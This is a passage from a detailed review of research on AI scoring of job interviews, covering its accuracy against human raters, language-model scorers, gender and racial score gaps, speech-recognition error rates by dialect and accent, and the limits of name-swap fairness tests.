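Conscientiousness is the trait with the best record of predicting grades. The raters' judgments of it correlated .15 and .19 with college grades in the two student groups. The machine's conscientiousness scores, from models trained on the other student group, correlated .04 and .05. Multiplying the machine's agreement with raters by the raters' correlation with grades gives expected correlations of about .07 and .10. With 161 and 270 students, chance could easily produce gaps this small, so the lower correlations aren't evidence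 that the models failed to capture the information in the raters' judgments that predicts grades.

Correlations with high-school grades and admission tests were somewhat stronger, up to .22. Some were negative, such as those between agreeableness scores and SAT math scores, which went as low as −.25. Conscientiousness scores correlated between .09 and .22 with ACT scores, and the raters' judgments correlated with them about as strongly. A score labeled "conscientiousness" may therefore partly reflect academic ability.

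Hickman, Tay and Woo's models are designed to score cognitive ability, and employers should consider racial differences in such scores before using them. The Black–White gap is much larger on ability tests than in structured interviews, so an interview model that measures ability more accurately is likely to show more of that gap in its scores.

### Interview performance and the gender gap

In a summary for employers, SIOP recommends caution about using Hickman and colleagues' results and notes that the study didn't examine bias. Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Beyond traditional interviews*. They had 710 people record a mock interview with eight questions about extraversion and conscientiousness, and trained models on the participants' words, voices and facial expressions. The models predicted personality and also ratings of interview performance, which are closer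 to what an employer wants to know.

The study reports accuracy as R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the scores explain. A common definition is:

R² = 1 − Σ(rating − score)² / Σ(rating − average rating)²

R² is 1 for a model that matches every rating and 0 for a model that does no better than giving everyone the average rating. The average R² was .32 for observers' ratings of the two traits, .12 for self-descriptions and .44 for interview performance, which implies correlations of at least roughly .57, .35 and .66. The correlation for observers' ratings is close to what Hickman and colleagues found for the same two traits within their groups (.65 and .42). The models also explained more of the variation in a trait when the question was relevant to it, which supports writing questions around what the employer wants to measure.

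Scores were only somewhat stable over seven months and fell short of the usual standards for hiring tests. A second paper from an overlapping team, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, appears to use mostly the same recordings, but it tested a model given only the transcripts. It covers 685 people who applied for a management traineeship at a fictitious company. When 145 of them repeated the interview after a median of seven months, the model's scores correlated .58 for extraversion, .40 for conscientiousness and .59 for interview performance between the two interviews. These correlations are still higher than the .26 to .35 that Hickman and colleagues cite for in-person interviews held a year apart.

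Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that their algorithm often enlarged gender differences in favor of women. The transcript model in the second paper shows the same pattern. In the table, a positive d means women scored higher than men.

| Source of the scores | Extraversion (d) | Conscientiousness (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' self-descriptions | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Trained human raters | 0.31 | 0.48 |
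| Transcript model trained on the raters | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

Gaps of this size would matter in hiring. Suppose an employer set a cutoff on conscientiousness that a fifth of women passed. If men's and women's scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, men would pass at 47% of the women's rate with the human ratings and at 32% with the transcript model's scores. Both are far below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

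However, the model may not have learned anything extra about gender. Its scores had a narrower spread than the raters', which could by itself widen the raters' gaps to as much as 0.5 for extraversion (R² = .36) and 1.0 for conscientiousness (R² = .23). In the paper's tests, neither of the model's gaps was significantly larger than the raters'.

It is also hard to say which of these gaps are errors. Women rated themselves as more conscientious than men did, and that gap was almost as large as the one in the raters' scores, so the raters may have seen a real difference among these volunteers. The extraversion gap looks more like an error, because women rated themselves only slightly higher than men did, but the raters and the transcript model scored them much higher. Either both sets of scores were biased in women's favor, or the women came across as more outgoing in the interview than they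 generally are.

Leaving out the picture seemed to remove one irrelevant influence, attractiveness. The human raters' extraversion scores correlated .25 with how attractive other raters found the person in a few seconds of video. The transcript model's scores correlated .13 with attractiveness, about the same as people's self-ratings did.

### Language models as scorers

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a general-purpose language model could rate people's traits from interviews without training on human ratings. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 that are now several generations old. Each prompt contained a person's transcript, the trait each question was about, and instructions to act as a psychologist, rate the person from 1 to 5 and give reasons.

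GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 predicted human ratings of extraversion better than the transcript model trained on those ratings, with R² of .53 and .40 against .36. They predicted conscientiousness ratings less well than the trained model, with R² of .11 and .08 against .23.

The conscientiousness result depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers didn't tell GPT-4 what the questions were for, its R² was about zero. When they named the narrower quality behind each question (organization, diligence, perfectionism or prudence), had GPT-4 rate each one and averaged the four ratings, R² rose to about .41, well above the trained model's. The same kind of guidance didn't help with extraversion, where GPT-4 did best without any (R² = .63). People probably show extraversion throughout an interview, whereas evidence of careful work comes up mainly when someone asks about it. Because the prompt can matter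 this much, an employer testing a language-model scorer should test the exact prompt it plans to use.

For interview performance, R² was below zero for both language models, so giving everyone the average rating would have produced smaller errors. The models may still have ranked candidates better than this suggests, because R² also penalizes scores that are uniformly too high or too low. Suppose recruiters' ratings have a standard deviation of half a point, and a scorer gives everyone exactly one point more than the recruiters do. Its R² is −3, but it would produce the same shortlist as the recruiters' ratings. Language models tend to score generously, and *Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models*, a paper on scoring personality from interview transcripts, attributes their low validity to this leniency.

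Zhang and colleagues therefore also simulated a shortlist, which depends only on ranking. When they picked fewer than ten of the 685 people, less than 10% of the language models' choices matched those of the human recruiters. The overlap passed 50% only when they picked more than 200. Picking 200 people at random would give an overlap of 29%, so the models had some skill, but not at picking the top few candidates, where employers need it most. This was partly because the models gave many people the same high score, especially when the prompt left out the job description. The recruiters' ratings were also an unreliable standard for choosing a top ten, since the average of two recruiters' ratings had a reliability of only .56.

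A language-model scorer can also give the same answer a different score each time. When GPT-4 scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets correlated .79 for extraversion, .61 for conscientiousness and .83 for interview performance. GPT-3.5 was less consistent on all three. Averaging several runs would make scores more reliable. If one run has a reliability of .61, the average of four should reach about .86. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls randomness, also made scores more repeatable, but it reduced agreement with the human raters on extraversion.

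The correlations between GPT-4's scores for interviews seven months apart were .59 for extraversion and .39 for conscientiousness, almost the same as the trained model's. Its interview-performance scores were very stable (.85), even though they matched the recruiters' poorly. Hickman and colleagues' self-description models also produced consistent scores that did not measure what they were supposed to.

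### Datasets and models from 2026

Newer studies have tested more models on more people, but several report only squared errors, which don't separate ranking people wrongly from scoring them too strictly or too generously. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, released 3,876 recorded answers from 646 US adults, who each answered six questions for another fictitious traineeship. They compared about 26 scoring methods on the 130 people set aside for testing.

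The best transcript-only model, a language model trained further on personality ratings, had an average squared error of .125. The best method combining words, sound and picture had an error of .123, so adding sound and picture barely reduced the error. The best picture-only model had an error of .161, and the best sound-only model had an error of .190. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did far worse without further training, with errors of .638 and .769.

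Two of the image models had identical errors on all four traits, averaging .214, as would happen if both gave nearly everyone the same score. If they did, .214 can serve as a baseline for the other models. Compared with that baseline, the best transcript model explains about 40% of the variation in ratings, in line with the earlier studies, while GPT-4's errors are about three times as large as the baseline. GPT-4's leniency could explain much of its additional error.

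In *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by showing language models examples that humans had scored. For each new person, their system finds five people from a different interview study who gave related answers but received varied ratings. Three small open-weight models read these examples and score the new person separately, and the system averages their scores.

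Adding examples reduced the average squared error against human ratings from .405 to .228 for 644 people in the AVI-Personality data, and from .199 to .165 for 677 people in another set of interviews. GPT-5, a larger and newer model, was further from the human ratings in both sets when given no examples, with errors of .646 and .252.

The improvement may mostly reflect better use of the rating scale. An error of .228 is about what giving everyone the same well-chosen score would produce on the AVI-Personality data, if the estimate of .214 is right. The three models also differed in which interviewees they scored highly. Their scores correlated between .53 and .74 with one another on the AVI-Personality interviews and between .75 and .80 on the others, so an employer could get a noticeably different shortlist by switching models.

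Wang and colleagues report that their trained system's scores correlated .49 with human ratings on RecruitView, a public set of 2,011 answers from just over 300 people, and .60 on interviews with 101 hotel employees. The hotel test was very small, and the 95% interval for its rank correlation (.64) ran from .43 to .71. The interval doesn't account for how much the result might change with a different split of the employees or at another hotel.

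Their system seemed to benefit from sound and video more than the AVI-Personality models did. Its rank correlation on RecruitView was .54 with all inputs, .49 without video, .46 without sound and .44 without the transcript. But the test set contained only about 30 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Experiments that vary the inputs for a larger group, such as Booth and colleagues' comparison of features, are a better guide to whether voice and face are worth including.

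### How sound the human ratings are

All of these results depend on treating human ratings as correct, which is more justified for some ratings than for others. For AVI-Personality, twelve raters trained for nine hours before scoring personality, and at least three scored each person. On the questions written for particular traits, their average ratings had reliabilities of .65 to .82. The ratings correlated with people's descriptions of themselves at .42 for extraversion and .41 for conscientiousness, well above the .09 for conscientiousness in Hickman and colleagues' study.

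Recruiters scored the same people on interview performance, and their ratings had a reliability of .38, or .58 after adjusting for some recruiters being stricter than others. Even with that adjustment, a model couldn't be expected to correlate above about .76 (√.58) with the ratings. Raters agreed less on interview performance, the judgment closest to an actual hiring decision, than on personality, so interview performance is a poor target for training a model.

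The recruiters also rated integrity, collegiality, social versatility and willingness to develop. These four ratings explained 87% of the variation in their ratings of overall performance, and a statistical analysis found a single factor behind all five ratings. The AVI-Personality paper takes this as support for the ratings, but it could equally mean that recruiters formed one overall impression and based all five ratings on it. If so, a model trained on these ratings would produce five scores that all reflect that same impression.

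Education accounted for about 4% of the variation in recruiters' ratings of interview performance, and gender for about 2%. Ethnicity accounted for 0.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence about race because the dataset has 467 White and 73 Black participants. The margin of error on a Black–White gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so the study could easily miss a gap as large as the 0.23 standard deviations for human structured interviews. Koutsoumpis and colleagues checked their machine scores for differences by gender, age and attractiveness, and Zhang and colleagues also checked education, but neither group checked race.

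Scores may also depend on who the raters are. In a Brookings Institution working paper, *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) report experiments with raters in the United States and India. The interviews came from a set of 100 videos supplied by the assessment company Aspiring Minds. The researchers randomly assigned raters to read the answers, listen to them or watch the video. Raters also completed questionnaires about their skill with numbers, their trust in their feelings, whether they seek the best option or settle for a good one, and their views on authority, nation and women's rights.

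The study found that raters can differ systematically, and that a scoring tool can account for some of the differences if developers measure them when collecting the training data. If raters who trust their feelings gave scores 0.3 points higher than other raters, and happened to rate most of the men's interviews, a model trained on those scores would learn to favor the way men in the sample talk. Developers who know which raters are generous could subtract the 0.3 points before training. Assigning interviews to raters at random would prevent most of the problem.

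Neither step removes a bias that all the raters share. The usual alternative is to check a finished model against fairness criteria. Teodorescu and colleagues argue that this doesn't always lead to a solution, partly because a model can't satisfy several of those criteria at once. Two of the paper's five authors worked for Aspiring Minds, which also had a chance to review it before publication.

### Volunteers and job applicants

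Apart from Wang and colleagues' hotel staff, participants were mostly paid volunteers or students earning course credit. The traineeship volunteers in Zhang and colleagues' study received $7. Hickman and colleagues' students seem to have taken the exercise seriously, and some recorded their answers three or more times to make a better impression. But applicants who need the job have stronger reasons to rehearse or exaggerate, and Hickman and colleagues note that nobody knew whether people could fake a better score. HireVue's models agreed with raters about as closely on real applicants' answers, which suggests that the lack of stakes in mock interviews doesn't greatly inflate agreement.

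The researchers also excluded people whom an employer would have to deal with. Zhang and colleagues excluded 262 of 947 volunteers: 100 for damaged files, 92 for unusual answer patterns on the personality questionnaire, 42 because raters judged that they were not taking part properly, and 28 for failing an attention check. The AVI-Personality team kept 646 of 793. Real applicants include people who have bad microphones or misunderstand the instructions, so accuracy is likely to be somewhat lower in actual use.

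Those who remained were fairly young and well educated. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' sample were 31 on average, and 65% had a college or postgraduate degree. Only 59 of the 685 had no education beyond high school. The AVI-Personality participants were 37 on average, and all were native English speakers. These samples provide little evidence of how the models would score a 60-year-old, an applicant for warehouse work or someone interviewing in a second language.

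None of the studies measured job performance. The recruiters judged how well people would suit a fictional traineeship, so there was no later work to compare with their ratings. The hotel employees had real jobs, but Wang and colleagues' system was meant to match HR staff's ratings of the employees' interview answers, not of their work.

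## Experiments that change the input: features, transcripts and identity cues

When a model scores women higher than men, researchers can't tell from the scores alone which part of the recording produced the gap. To find out, they can change one part of the input, keep the rest the same, and score the same people again. They have varied the types of features a model uses, the transcript, and names and other identity cues.

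### Words, voice and face compared

Booth and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of features, using the same mock interviews from which they tried to guess speakers' gender. They recruited 733 people, mostly upper-level undergraduates, through several universities and the research site Prolific. Each person answered up to six questions for a generic manager or team-lead job, producing 4,255 videos of one to three minutes each.

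Research assistants with one to two hours of training rated the interviews, usually with four assistants rating each person. They judged on a five-point scale whether they would recommend hiring the person and whether the person would perform well on the job. The average of these ratings, called hireability, had a reliability of .67. It correlated .15 with a test of general mental ability and .22 with a verbal test.

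The sample had 465 women and 262 men. The researchers dropped women until the groups were equal in size and their average ratings differed by at most 0.05 standard deviations. Because the human ratings then favored neither gender, any gap in the machine scores had to come from the modeling or from chance. But the experiment can't show what a model does with ratings that favor one gender.

The models were random forests, which average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. One used about 5,650 verbal features, one used the voice, one used the face and upper body, and one used all three. The researchers trained and tested each model 100 times, splitting the same 524 people differently each time, and the table shows the averages. Agreement is the correlation between the model's and the raters' rankings, and the next column is the women's correlation minus the men's. The adverse impact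 ratio is based on passing the top 10%.

| Input | Agreement with raters | Women's agreement minus men's | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | .45 | .04 | .87 |
| Voice | .35 | .07 | .87 |
| Face and movement | .16 | .15 | .52 |
| All combined | .46 | .09 | .76 |

Adding voice and visual features to words raised agreement by only .01. It also doubled the accuracy gap between women and men and pushed the adverse impact ratio below the four-fifths rule's .80 threshold. Based on these figures, an employer has little reason to analyze anything except words.

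The evidence that voice and face add bias is weaker than the evidence that they add little accuracy. The combined model ranked women more accurately than men in all 100 runs, but every run used the same people, so the runs don't show whether the gap would appear in a new sample. With 262 people in each group, the margin of error on the accuracy gap is about .14 for the combined model and .17 for the visual one, so neither gap is clearly different from zero. Booth and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Muralidhar and colleagues in which a model was more accurate for men, so the direction of the gap may vary from sample to sample.

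Chance also lowers the adverse impact ratio. The researchers always divided the smaller pass rate by the larger one, so an imbalance in either direction brings the ratio below 1. If a model that ignored gender picked 52 of these 524 people, the ratio would average about .82. The combined model's .76 corresponds to roughly 30 people of one gender and 22 of the other, which could easily happen by chance. The visual model's .52 corresponds to about 34 and 18, and chance would produce a split that uneven in only two or three samples out of a hundred. The visual model therefore looks the worst on every measure except how well it reveals gender, on which voice is worse.

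### Two ways of removing gender information

Booth and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was gender-norming, in which they scaled each feature separately for men and women. A man and a woman whose pitch is one standard deviation above the average for their own gender then get the same value, although the woman's voice is higher.

In feature removal, they trained a model to guess gender, deleted the ten features it relied on most, and repeated both steps until no features were left. They then kept the set of features from which the model's guesses were closest to chance. In the table, gender predictability is the AUROC described earlier, where .50 is random guessing.

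| Input and remedy | Agreement with raters | Gender predictability | Women's agreement minus men's | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, no remedy | .45 | .73 | .04 | .87 |
| Words, gender-normed | .46 | .99 | .05 | .88 |
| Words, features removed | .36 | .51 | .01 | .85 |
| Voice, no remedy | .35 | .99 | .07 | .87 |
| Voice, gender-normed | .35 | .69 | .10 | .88 |
| Voice, features removed | .11 | .45 | .05 | .85 |
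| Face, no remedy | .16 | .79 | .15 | .52 |
| Face, gender-normed | .16 | .58 | .16 | .60 |
| Face, features removed | .07 | .45 | .15 | .80 |
| Combined, no remedy | .46 | .98 | .09 | .76 |
| Combined, gender-normed | .46 | .99 | .10 | .81 |
| Combined, features removed | .38 | .51 | .00 | .87 |

Gender-norming made gender harder to predict from voice and face, but almost perfectly predictable from words. Booth and colleagues attribute the failure with words to known differences in how men and women use language. The scaling itself probably contributed too, because most people never use most words. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women use a certain word, and the feature is 1 for people who use it and 0 for everyone else. After scaling within each gender, the 0 becomes −0.50 for men and −0.33 for women. A model can then infer the gender of anyone who didn't use the word from their scaled value.

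Gender-norming also slightly widened the accuracy gaps. Booth and colleagues recommend against it, and US employers can't use it because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed adjusting test scores by group.

Removing features made gender harder to guess, but in the words-only model it also clearly reduced agreement with raters, from .45 to .36, presumably because some of the deleted features also helped to predict hireability. The accuracy gap shrank from .04 to .01 and the adverse impact ratio barely changed. Both changes are well within the margin of error, so the experiment shows no clear gain in fairness for this model beyond making gender harder to guess. Even that gain may be somewhat smaller with new applicants, because the researchers used the same people to select the features and to test the models.

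Booth and colleagues rate the combined model with features removed as the best balance of accuracy, bias and fairness, with the words-only version close behind. The two models are nearly the same, because about 3,760 of the roughly 3,768 features left in the combined model came from words, eight from voice and practically none from the face. The combined model's good results therefore don't show that developers can make voice and facial analysis fair. Other researchers have kept all the features and penalized group differences while fitting the model, as a later section describes.

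The experiment didn't test race, and it didn't measure what share of any gender gap would remain in a sample where men's and women's ratings differ.

### Speech recognition errors by group

A model that uses only words still depends on the program that turns speech into text. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence of racial differences in such programs, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The team tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers. The recordings came from research on regional speech, and the team matched 2,141 snippets from each group on speaker age, speaker gender and length.

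The average word error rate was .35 for Black speakers and .19 for White speakers. Black men had the highest rate (.41), followed by Black women (.30), White men (.21) and White women (.17). Microsoft's service had the fewest errors overall, but its rates were still .27 for Black speakers and .15 for White speakers.

The averages understate how often a transcript was useless. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of snippets from White speakers.

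Dialect seems to explain much of the gap. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few features of African American English, the median error rate was .20, close to the .18 for White speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used about four times as many of these features per word, the median error rate was .38. The racial gap was just as large when Black and White speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from how the services processed sound rather than from unfamiliar vocabulary. However, the recordings of Black and White speakers came from separate collections made in different places, so differences in audio quality may have contributed.

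Newer systems make far fewer errors on clear recordings. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested several generations of models on Fair-Speech, a set of phone recordings labeled by ethnicity. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for White speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. A newer Qwen3 model had an error rate of 4.73% overall and 8.5% for Black speakers, which is lower than Whisper's rate for Black speakers but 1.8 times Qwen3's overall rate.

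Smaller speech models make more errors. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) used the same recordings to test models built on Whisper. With the small version of Whisper, the error rate was 36.3% for Black speakers, 23.3% for White speakers and 17.9% for Asian speakers. Removing two layers to make the model cheaper to run raised the rates to 49.1%, 32.9% and 28.9%. An interview vendor that says it uses "Whisper" could therefore have a negligible or a large racial gap in error rates, depending on the version.

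The recording also affects transcription accuracy. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, studied home healthcare patients talking with nurses. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, reports the study's median error rates for Amazon's general transcription service as 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. By contrast, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used good recordings of people from Washington State reading single words in a fixed sentence. In 2022, Amazon's service got 9% of words wrong for African American speakers and 7% for White speakers. Averaged over four companies' services, the error rates were 20% for African American speakers, 15% for White speakers, 23% for ChicanX speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama community. Those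 averages come from only four speakers per group.

| Source | Speech | System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Research interviews | Five commercial services | 35% | 19% |
| Scott and colleagues | Words read aloud | Four commercial services, 2022 | 20% | 15% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | Patients talking with nurses | Amazon, general service | 50% (median) | 33% (median) |
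| *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* | Phone recordings | Built on Whisper small | 36.3% | 23.3% |
| *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* | Phone recordings | Whisper large, version 3 | 10.25% | 9.42% |

None of these recordings are job interviews, but a later section covers Amazon's research on its own assessments, which reports error rates by accent. A recorded interview probably falls between the phone recordings and the home visits, because applicants speak alone and try to be clear, but answer at length, without a script, on whatever microphone they own.

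Progress is less steady for people who speak English as a second language. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26, between American and Vietnamese-accented English.

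The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it was widening again by the latest releases. Some new systems were much worse than their predecessors for particular accents, in one case by 65 percentage points. These gaps compare the standard accent with the accent with the worst results, so they are larger than a typical second-language speaker would experience. Some of the systems were also designed more to cover many languages than to be accurate in English. Still, an employer can't assume that a software update will help every applicant.

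An overall error rate also doesn't show which words are transcribed wrongly. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers, focusing on two common features of African American English. One is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tess". The other is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy".

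Leaving out the verb raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Dropping the consonant had little effect on the overall rate but often caused an error in the word itself. That could matter for a scoring model that counts words, since "project", "client" and "cost" all end in such clusters. When both features occurred together, their effects simply added up. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the effects of these two features didn't consistently shrink.

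### Whether transcription errors change interview scores

A gap in error rates doesn't necessarily produce a gap in scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested this with two sets of mock interviews, of 1,014 and 414 people. They obtained five transcripts of each interview, one from a human and four from speech recognition systems, and trained and tested scoring models on each kind. Since the people, answers and human ratings stayed the same, any difference in the results had to come from the transcripts or from fitting the models to them.

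The commercial services had significant accuracy gaps in nearly all the comparisons by first language, race and gender, and the size of the gaps varied by service. For race, the team compared people of color with White interviewees and also looked at Black interviewees separately.

These gaps didn't lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores. The researchers checked whether the machine scores tracked human ratings less closely for one group than for another, and whether the difference between group averages was larger in the machine scores than in the human ratings. This is the best evidence available on the question because it tests whether the errors affect the final scores.

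The transcription errors might have so little effect because a scoring model adds up evidence from hundreds of words, and many of the errors are in words such as "the" that have little weight. A model trained on machine transcripts can also learn to account for recurring errors. If a transcription service often writes "tess" for "test", the model can give both spellings a similar weight.

The made-up scoring model from earlier gave words about results a weight of 0.30. Suppose an average answer contains eight such words, with a standard deviation of four, and transcription errors affect them as often as other words. With the 16-point gap in Koenecke and colleagues' study, Black applicants would lose about 1.3 more of these words. This would lower their scores by about 0.10 points on the five-point scale, which could keep some of them off a shortlist. With the gap of less than one point for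 the large version of Whisper, their scores would fall by about 0.005 points, which would hardly ever matter.

Unchanged group averages are only partly reassuring, because a few people can still do badly. Koenecke and colleagues found that unusable transcripts were much more common for Black speakers. HireVue sends interviews with very uncertain transcripts to a person, which protects applicants from a meaningless score. But if one group's interviews are sent more often, its members will wait for human review more often.

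The study also trained its scoring models on the kind of transcript they would later score. A language-model scorer is not usually trained this way. It may correctly infer what a garbled sentence meant, or it may lower the applicant's score for incoherence. Transcripts can also contain words that nobody said. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports that such invented words made the large version of Whisper do worse than the small one on Indian accents. A scorer given only the transcript cannot check it against the recording.

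### Indian and British interviews scored by language models

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared real groups and also tested the effect of names. The researchers recorded mock interviews with 100 job-seeking students at an Indian university and 100 job seekers recruited online in the UK and Ireland. They transcribed the answers with Whisper and replaced names, cities and organizations with placeholders. Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, then rated 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

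The Indian transcripts scored lower than the UK ones on everything except self-promotion, where Gemini's scores didn't differ significantly. GPT-4o's hireability scores imply that a randomly chosen Indian transcript would outscore a randomly chosen UK one only about 24% of the time, which corresponds to a d of roughly −1.0. That gap is several times as large as the Black–White gap in structured interviews scored by people.

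The researchers next checked whether style explained the gap by controlling for vocabulary variety, sentence length, reading ease, hedging words such as "maybe" and assertive words such as "clearly". UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability, 0.49 on positive impression, 0.28 on self-promotion and 0.83 on storytelling, all on five-point scales.

To test the effect of names, the researchers took 50 of the Indian transcripts and made eight versions of each, with names that suggested a man or a woman, from north or south India, of upper or lower caste. Region and caste made no significant difference to GPT-4o's scores. Gender had small effects on hireability and positive impression, but they disappeared in follow-up comparisons. The researchers never put British names on Indian transcripts or Indian names on British ones, so this test did not measure whether an Indian name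 contributes to the gap between the countries.

That gap may come from differences between the participants rather than bias. The Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older, and all the UK participants spoke English as their first language. Older people have more work experience to talk about, which might be why the largest remaining gap was in storytelling. Without human ratings of the same answers, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from weaker answers and how much from the way the models score different kinds of English.

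Transcription errors could also have contributed. The researchers used the base version of Whisper, one of the smaller ones. They reviewed 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most errors involved names, which they had removed. They acknowledge that subtler errors may have remained, particularly in the Indian transcripts.

### A vendor's test and evidence from résumés

*Rethinking interviews*, by Eightfold, which sells hiring software, describes a swap test of the company's AI interviewer. Eightfold created synthetic candidates, changed their names or other signs of gender or race, and put both versions through an interview with the same plan and scoring criteria. It tested 275 pairs for gender and 275 for race. The average score went from 3.90 to 3.92 when gender changed and from 3.90 to 3.93 when race changed, which Eightfold gives as differences of 0.4% and 0.8%. The company concludes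 that the system treats candidates fairly across races and genders.

The averages don't support such a broad conclusion. The original candidates were a mix of genders and races, so the swaps presumably went in both directions. Suppose the software took 0.2 points off every woman's score, and half of the original candidates were women. After the swap, the other half would be women. Both averages would be 0.1 points too low, so the difference between them would be zero. To detect the penalty, Eightfold would have to report score changes for male-to-female and female-to-male swaps separately. It would also have to do this for each pair of races, but its published race result is one average covering Asian, Hispanic, White and Black candidates.

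In résumé studies, language models sometimes do respond to identity cues, but not always in the same direction. Rao and colleagues cite research by Wilson and Caliskan in which résumé-screening models disadvantaged Black and female names. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that some favored Black candidates and women for certain jobs, such as software engineering.

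Castleman and colleagues showed each model two equally qualified résumés with different identity cues. Some cues were names, and others were explicit, such as a leadership award from a professional association for the group. The models should have declined to choose between equally qualified candidates, but they often picked one. This design may detect preferences that scoring candidates one at a time would miss, because a model could rate both candidates 4 out of 5 and still consistently pick the same one when forced to choose.

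These results come from written applications, so they don't show how large any effect would be in interviews. They mean that after a vendor changes models, an employer can't rely on an old test, whatever that test found.

### Why a name swap can miss group differences

A name is only one of the ways in which group membership can affect a score. For a system that scores transcripts, the gap between two groups is roughly:

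gap in scores = effect of names + effect of wording and dialect + effect of transcription errors + effect of differences in content

A name swap keeps the rest of the text the same, so it measures only the effect of names. Suppose that effect is zero, but wording lowers one group's scores by 0.15 standard deviations and transcription errors lower them by another 0.05. The swap test would show no difference. If the effects simply add, though they can combine in more complicated ways, the group would still score 0.2 standard deviations lower (d = −0.2). If a fifth of the reference group passes, the lower-scoring group's pass rate would then fall below the four-fifths threshold.

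Names may also matter less in interviews than in résumés. An applicant has little reason to say their own name while describing how they handled a difficult customer, and a vendor can leave the name out of the model's input. If the system rarely encounters names, passing a test that changes them is weak evidence of fairness. And if the system analyzes sound, changing a name in the text does not change the voice or the gender it reveals.

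Dialect is harder to remove than a name because it appears throughout the answer. Koenecke and colleagues measured the perplexity of certain phrases under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next words, so higher values mean less predictable text. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". This difference applied to particular constructions, not to Black speakers' speech as a whole. Overall, their snippets were slightly more predictable than White speakers', partly because they contained fewer different words.

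Current models are far better, and a model that finds a phrase unlikely won't necessarily give the speaker a low score. But African American English is still rare in training text. Mojarad and Tang cite research that found it in at most 0.18% of the documents in open training collections. A name swap can't show whether a language-model scorer marks down an answer in that dialect. A direct test would be to write the same answer in two dialects, have fluent speakers of each confirm that the meaning is the same, and compare the scores. To isolate the effect of accent, researchers could have speakers with different accents read the same script and run the recordings through the full system, including speech recognition.

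The content of an answer can also reveal an applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) uses 20 fictional résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and changes only a closing section of additional information. That section suggests an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through cues that range from explicit to subtle, while every résumé lists English as the only language. An interview applicant may likewise mention a community group or a family business abroad in a relevant story. Such details remain after names are deleted, and removing them could also remove evidence of skill.

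Some differences in the content of answers reflect real differences in experience. To separate these from a penalty for dialect, researchers need an independent judgment of the answers, usually from trained human raters, who are also imperfect.

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, made such a comparison with text that people had written themselves, so the test covered differences in wording that a name swap leaves out. They had ChatGPT sort 8,479 chat messages from online team tasks into categories such as sharing or asking for information, and compared the results with those of two trained raters. ChatGPT's agreement with the raters followed the same pattern across gender and racial groups as the raters' agreement with each other. But only 35 of the 431 participants were Black and 32 were Asian. The messages were also typed rather than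 spoken, and deciding whether a message shares information is easier than judging how well someone answered an interview question.

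## HireVue's field study: job performance and group differences

In June 2024, Liff and colleagues published a study in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that compared interview scores with job performance at five employers. Mock interviews don't allow this comparison because the volunteers never start the job. The study also reported score gaps by gender and race among real job applicants.

### Fifteen scores and how well they match raters

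The study covers fifteen competencies, each with its own text-only ridge regression model fitted to human ratings. HireVue took the answers from its archive of US interviews, mostly for entry-level jobs. Of the roughly 27,800 applicants, 52% were women. Software that estimated race from video stills classified 36% as White, 33% as Hispanic, 17% as Black and 14% as Asian.

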